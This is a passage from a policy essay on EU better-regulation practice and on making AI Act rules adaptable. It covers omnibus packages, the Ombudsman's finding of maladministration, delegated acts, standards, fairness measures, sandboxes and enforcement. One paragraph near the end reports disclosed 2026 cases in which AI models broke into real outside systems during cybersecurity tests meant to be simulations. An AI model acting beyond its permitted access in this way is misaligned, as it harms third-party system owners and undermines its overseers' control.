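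Officials adopted "one in, one out" much faster than foresight, though both came from the same 2021 Communication. Anglmayer and colleagues report that the Commission began with ten pilot assessments and that nearly all the assessments they reviewed were applying the rule by the third quarter of 2022, though the calculations were uneven and often opaque. The most likely explanation is that the rule requires officials to produce a specific figure, while the commitment on foresight is much looser.

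The Commission's organisation may be another obstacle. In *The new Commission needs better mechanisms to anticipate the crises to come*, the European Policy Centre praises the brainpower of the Joint Research Centre but considers it too slow and too far from the Commission's leaders. It proposes a new directorate for strategy and foresight at the top of the Commission. Umbach (2024), in *Futures in EU governance*, likewise argues that governments need to give foresight a permanent institutional place if they want it to affect decisions. That would help, but such bodies can still be closed. Portugal closed its government department for planning and foresight in 2012 and had to set up a new centre in 2021.

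### The omnibus packages

Since 2025 the Commission has put much of its effort into "omnibus" packages, bundles of amendments that simplify several laws at once. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €22b red tape cuts as single market focus deepens* (2026) reports that the Commission had proposed twelve of them by 4 November 2026 and estimated that these and other simplification measures could save more than €22 billion a year. That estimate doesn't account for anything of value the public might lose in exchange. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry complains the drive is too slow, while digital-rights groups complain it goes too far.

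The first package, Omnibus I, reduced large companies' duties to report on sustainability and to check their suppliers for abuses. The Commission called it urgent and proposed it without an impact assessment. Campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. Anjinho considered the case together with similar complaints about proposals on migrant smuggling and farm policy. Anjinho's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) confirms her finding that the procedural failings in the three cases together amounted to maladministration.

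The Commission's rules allow it to skip steps when a matter is urgent but don't define urgency. The Commission cited geopolitical change in the migration case, protests in the farming case and its leaders' evolving priorities for Omnibus I. Anjinho objected that on this reading anything could be urgent if the leadership decided so. She also found that Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on Omnibus I. The Commission maintained that it had objective reasons to hurry in all three cases and needs room to act fast. That argument is persuasive for a sudden crisis but much less so for a change in the Commission's own priorities, which it can schedule.

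If officials skip the impact assessment, they have no obvious occasion to use foresight scenarios before the proposal goes out. The Commission's plan of April 2026 may make skipping it easier. The plan lists four considerations for deciding whether a proposal is urgent, including the "political context" and the anticipation of shocks or crises. An official who foresaw a crisis could cite it as a reason to skip the study in which colleagues would have examined it. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, warned in *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?* (2026) that the plan risked "entrenching political shortcuts". In June, Anjinho called the reference to political context too vague and said that urgent lawmaking could still become the norm. She closed the cases without deciding whether the Commission's promises were enough, because it had not yet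 revised its rules.

The revision was still under way in October. In *By Invitation Only* (2026), a report from the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues object that the revision leaves exemptions from consultation to a single commissioner. The people who complained to the Ombudsman had pointed out that this commissioner is also responsible for simplification, so he might have to rule on his own proposals. In *Better regulation does not mean deregulation* (2026), the European Economic and Social Committee supported simpler rules but asked for stronger evidence and clearer safeguards.

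Renda suggested in 2022 that if the Commission skips a law's impact assessment, it should review the law within two years of its implementation. At the time, the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine were the main reasons for rushing laws. Australia already required such reviews for major rules that the government had introduced without an assessment or with a seriously deficient one. A review of Omnibus I could show whether companies saved as much as the Commission expected and whether investors or workers abroad were worse off.

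Omnibus I cuts reporting, so some of the data reviewers would need may no longer exist. The Commission would have to decide at adoption what to keep collecting. A review also comes too late to influence the vote. In the migration case, the Parliament carried out its own substitute impact assessments, which is more work for legislators but can give them the evidence while they can still change the law.

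## What would adaptable rules for AI look like, and what could go wrong?

Reviewing a rushed law two years later is one way to learn from events. ESIR has a broader formula, "learn to prepare" and "prepare to learn". Dixson-Declève and colleagues wrote about crises in general, but both halves also apply to laws on technology.

The AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. Officials preparing for change would imagine several ways hiring could develop. Employers might buy a specialised program, ask a general chatbot to rank the CVs, or receive ten thousand applications overnight because applicants use AI agents to apply. If the law covered only sellers of specialised programs, it would miss the chatbot. Officials could keep an option in reserve, such as a power to extend the law's duties to chatbots, and train a few inspectors to test them.

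An adaptable rule for hiring software would specify in advance what records employers must keep, who will study them and who can change the rule. Without those records, an inspector might suspect in 2029 that the software was rejecting older applicants but have no earlier figures for comparison. If changing the rule required new legislation, the fix might take as long as the AI Act, which took three years from proposal to adoption.

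The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, uses the same reasoning in *AI preparedness*. It recommends measures that should help Europe whether AI progress continues at its recent pace, levels off or becomes more disruptive.

### How strict should a rule be?

In ESIR's 2024 brief, Richardson and colleagues list options ranging from "doing nothing" through self-regulation, awareness campaigns, labels and nudges to co-regulation and prescriptive rules. Under co-regulation, public authorities typically set the aims and companies help work out the details. The group wants governments to choose according to a technology's maturity and risks. An app that identifies birdsong probably needs no special rule, a realistic fake video might need a label, and software that guides a surgical robot needs detailed requirements.

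Deciding whether to act or wait is harder when a technology is immature but possibly very dangerous. CEPS's *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks*, a commentary from September 2026, describes an increasingly divisive debate in which some people fear AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and systems that improve themselves. Officials can't wait for that debate to end. They could begin with duties that are fairly cheap and useful in most scenarios, such as reporting serious incidents and letting inspectors test AI systems, and add stricter ones if evidence of danger grows.

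ESIR also proposes "societal readiness levels", which measure how well a society accepts and is prepared for a new technology. According to EERA's *New European Commission report flags key role of foresight* (2025), the group wants researchers to consider societal readiness from the earliest stages. Preparedness is worth measuring, but acceptance is a poor guide to safety. For example, millions of people began using ChatGPT within weeks of its release, before schools had decided how to handle its use for homework.

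Companies and charities can prepare only if they know what officials expect. ESIR's rapporteur, Paweł Świeboda, has criticised the Commission's Observatory of Critical Technologies for sending classified reports to member states, and would like a public tool for tracking such technologies. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of Europe's weak points could help its adversaries, but not everything in a horizon scan is that sensitive.

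### What can the EU change without a new law?

In 2022, Renda called it "almost inevitable" that EU digital laws would combine broad principles with technical standards. He asked the Commission for guidance on how much detail to put in a law and how much to leave to standards or delegated acts. Delegated acts let the Commission supplement or amend less essential parts of a law, if the legislators have granted it that power. Parliament or the Council can block such an act.

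The AI Act, as legislators adopted it in 2024, already mixes these methods.

| Part of the AI Act | How the EU can change it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| List of high-risk uses | Delegated act | New uses must fall within eight existing areas |
| Computing threshold for the most powerful models | Delegated act | Parliament or the Council can object |
| Technical detail for high-risk systems | Standards | Private bodies write them |
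| Practical guidance for general-purpose models | Code of practice | Companies can refuse to sign |
| List of banned practices | New legislation | Slow, though the Commission reviews the list every year |
| Dates on which duties begin | New legislation | Slow |

The computing threshold shows why this flexibility is useful. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs extra safeguards, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. If engineers found a method that needed only a tenth as many, a developer could build an equally capable model with just over 10²⁴ calculations, and it would fall below the threshold. The Commission can lower the threshold by delegated act, or designate that model as posing systemic risk without waiting for the threshold to change.

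The Commission has less freedom with the list of high-risk uses. Education is one of the list's eight areas, so it could add a new kind of school software if the software was at least as risky as the uses already listed. Only legislators could add companion chatbots for lonely people, which don't belong to any of the areas. This seems a sensible division, since extending the law to a new part of life is a bigger decision than updating a number.

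The start dates caused more trouble. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, and companies expected to use technical standards to work out how to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 target for producing them. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with final deadlines in December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Because the original dates were in the Act, the Commission needed Parliament and the Council to amend it.

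Such a link would have been useful from the start, since late standards were foreseeable. But it gives companies a reason to delay the standards, which their employees help write. The final deadlines are therefore essential, but they work only if legislators don't move them again.

Companies also dislike rules that keep changing. According to surveys cited in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026), uncertainty about how to interpret the Act has made firms hesitate to invest and left them unevenly prepared. Frequent revision could make this worse. For example, if a firm spends €300,000 adapting its hiring software to rules that change every three years, the cost averages €100,000 a year. That would rise to €300,000 a year if the rules changed annually and the firm had to start again each time.

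Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, argues that officials should treat most changes of course as learning rather than mistakes. That is a healthy attitude for a regulator, but firms still have to pay to adapt to each change. Officials could reduce that cost by revising rules on a published timetable, giving long notice and keeping faster changes for serious dangers. A fixed law doesn't guarantee certainty either, as shown by the original draft of the AI Act, which had no provisions on general-purpose models.

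### Who decides what the standards mean?

The people who write technical standards sometimes have to make political choices. For example, the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't set a figure for how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

Suppose a hiring program shortlists 20% of male applicants and 15% of female applicants. The women's rate is 75% of the men's. By a long-standing rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of possible discrimination, so the program would fail. If a European standard set the limit at 70%, it would pass.

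Now suppose that 40% of the men and 30% of the women have the required qualification, and the program shortlists half of the qualified applicants in each group. The rates are still 20% and 15%, but by this measure the program is fair, because a qualified woman has the same chance as a qualified man. Someone has to choose between the two measures, and the choice depends partly on whether employers should make up for unequal access to qualifications, a question on which engineers have no special authority.

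Large companies can pay staff to attend standards meetings for years, which few charities or trade unions can afford. As a safeguard, the Commission assesses a standard before giving it legal effect, and can write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or neglect fundamental rights. Companies may also comply in another way, but they must then show that their method works, so most will probably follow the standard.

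It would be better for legislators to choose the measure of fairness, or for the Commission to choose it through a delegated act that legislators can block, and for standards bodies to work out how to test for it. This would be somewhat slower, but it would limit cost-benefit analysis to the narrower rules for which Renda accepts it. The method is much more useful for comparing two testing procedures than for deciding what fairness is.

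### Trying rules out first

The toolbox's chapter on experiments, Tool #69, suggests officials can write regulatory sandboxes into a law. Renda warned in 2022 that this might remain a "theoretical opportunity". He wanted the Commission to run experiments itself, or draw on organised trials in member states, while still preparing a proposal. For the hiring law, three countries might each try a different test for bias before the Commission chose one.

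Renda recommended a general experimentation clause in EU law, which would let authorities relax particular rules for a trial. He also recommended arrangements for designing experiments, coordinating national ones and sharing the results. France has used its national experimentation scheme to let farm robots travel on certain public roads.

Ahern supports such clauses but wants them precise, because an all-purpose clause would create uncertainty and could undermine the rules it suspends. A clause for self-driving cars, for example, should specify the purpose of the test and which rules the authority may waive, such as the requirement for a licensed driver. Ahern also suggests conditions on staff qualifications and insurance, and a power to stop the trial. The two proposals are compatible if a general EU law sets out the procedure and each specific law lists the rules that authorities may relax.

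Under the AI Act, every member state had to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other states, by August 2026. In a sandbox, a company agrees on a plan with the supervising authority, develops or tests its system under supervision and receives a report at the end. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it avoids fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any harm to others. Spain passed rules for a sandbox in 2023, before the Act was final. Ahern calls it a "tall order" for authorities to both supervise safe testing and help companies comply with the Act.

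A sandbox may also compromise the regulators. An official who has spent six months helping a start-up fix its hiring software will find it awkward to say that the product should not be sold. The company may also advertise its place in the sandbox as a seal of approval, which gives it an advantage over competitors that didn't get in. Authorities can limit these problems by choosing participants through open calls and assigning different staff to the final inspection. The appliedAI Institute's *Policy Brief Regulatory Sandbox* proposes including civil society as well, so that regulators don't hear only from companies.

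Publishing the results would help most, but under the Act the final report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. A company whose software failed has good reason to refuse. The authority still learns from the failure, but other developers and job applicants may not. Legislators could require a short public summary that leaves out trade secrets.

ESIR's 2023 brief favours decentralised experiments, which can suit local conditions, though it acknowledges that they require more coordination. With many national sandboxes, a company might also look for the most lenient authority. Someone therefore has to compare the results. The Joint Research Centre (2026) has done this for energy sandboxes, recording the technologies tested and the exemptions granted to help officials design new sandboxes.

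Richardson and colleagues recommend regulatory "greenhouses" alongside sandboxes. The name suggests shelter for young technologies while they develop, whereas a sandbox is for testing a particular product. The group also calls for regular audits, which matter in both settings because a company may behave differently once the supervised trial ends.

Legislators can test a rule on a larger scale through pilot regulation, a temporary set of rules that companies may choose to join. Ahern's main EU example, which began in March 2023, lets firms trade and settle financial instruments using distributed ledgers, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. Firms must justify each exemption they want. Before the scheme began, legislators required the EU's financial markets authority to report on its risks, costs and benefits and recommend whether it should continue. But Ahern acknowledged in 2025 that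 there was no empirical study of how such experiments affect later policy, so the case for them still rests mostly on plausibility.

### Letting software check the software

Renda also asked for guidance on "RegTech", the digital tools companies use to comply with rules, and "SupTech", the tools authorities use to supervise companies. Together they would be the quickest form of "prepare to learn", because a regulator could notice a problem within days instead of waiting years for an evaluation. For example, an employer's hiring software might calculate shortlisting rates by age and sex every night and send them to the regulator, whose program would flag sudden changes.

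Companies will concentrate on whatever the regulator's program measures. A developer could keep the shortlisting rates equal while the software sent older applicants to worse jobs. Regulators would need to change the tests from time to time and keep inspecting some companies in person. They would also hold sensitive data about millions of job applicants, which is a risk in itself. Renda noted that algorithmic inspections require special skills, so the software won't necessarily save a regulator money at first.

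### When flexibility weakens protection

Rules that officials can change easily are also easier to weaken, and voluntary schemes are the easiest to weaken. According to the OECD's *Regulating for the future*, industry-led approaches can respond faster to new technology but have at times left the public poorly protected. Companies can also leave voluntary schemes, as X, formerly Twitter, did when it withdrew from the EU's voluntary code on disinformation.

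The code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar weakness. Independent experts drafted it with companies and other groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025, about two months late and three weeks before the legal duties it covers took effect. Most leading developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Unlike the disinformation code, this one is backed by the AI Act, so a developer that doesn't sign must still meet its legal duties and show how it does so. That makes a flexible code much safer, provided the Commission enforces those duties.

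Legislators can also limit the direction of change. The Commission may remove a use from the AI Act's high-risk list only if it no longer poses significant risks and the removal doesn't lower the overall level of protection. Parliament and the Council face no such condition when they amend the Act itself. So the more serious threat to protection in 2025 came through ordinary legislation, and a rigid law would not have prevented it.

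Opinions differ on whether the Digital Omnibus was a reasonable correction. Delaying a duty is fair if companies have no agreed way to meet it, but the delay harms applicants whom biased software rejects in the meantime. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that a deregulatory turn could bring the EU some gains but posed profound risks to democratic oversight. It also thought that strict rules would look like bureaucratic overreach unless Europe did more to build its own AI.

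Sometimes events call for more protection. In October, Jahangir (2026) reported in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the argument over who is responsible when a system causes harm, including during testing. Anthropic disclosed four cases in 2026 in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were meant to be simulations. The AI Act exempts most testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a simulation accidentally connected to the internet. The Commission cannot rewrite that exemption by delegated act. It has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to claim compensation, and some are now calling for a replacement.

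### Who will do the work?

Experts on European AI policy seem to think enforcement matters more than clever drafting. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that brings out disagreements among experts instead of pushing them towards consensus. In 2024 they invited 203 people, of whom 22 answered the first questionnaire, 19 answered the second and 12 answered both. The resulting panel of 29 was mostly academics, policymakers and people from think tanks and other non-profits.

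The panel rated possible developments for likelihood and desirability on five-point scales and explained their answers. One was that the EU would set up new ways for the public to take part in AI governance, such as citizen panels. The experts tended to find greater participation desirable but unlikely. They disagreed about which dangers to democracy mattered most. Concentration of power especially concerned 55% of them, disinformation 46% and algorithmic discrimination 41%. But they broadly agreed that the future of AI regulation would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on the scope or technical details of the law.

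Ojanen and colleagues see this as a challenge to the EU's faith in sandboxes and in "technology-neutral" rules, which avoid naming particular technologies. The evidence is modest because the panel was small, with only two industry members in the first round and one in the second, and the experts answered before any of the Act's duties applied. The researchers also admitted newcomers to the second round and gave them only general findings from the first, so the experts had less chance to test one another's views than in a traditional Delphi. The conclusion is still plausible, because a sandbox needs supervisors and a delegated act needs someone to notice that the old rule has stopped working.

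By October 2026, Jahangir was reporting growing doubts about whether regulators had the resources to enforce the AI Act. Renda has raised a similar concern about the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's October 2025 plan to spread AI through eleven sectors. According to a secondhand account by HumanXAI (2026), he pointed to its heavy implementation burden and lack of a dedicated budget. The strategy promotes AI rather than regulating it, but carrying it out and enforcing the Act both require people who understand the technology, and public authorities have to compete with AI companies to hire them.
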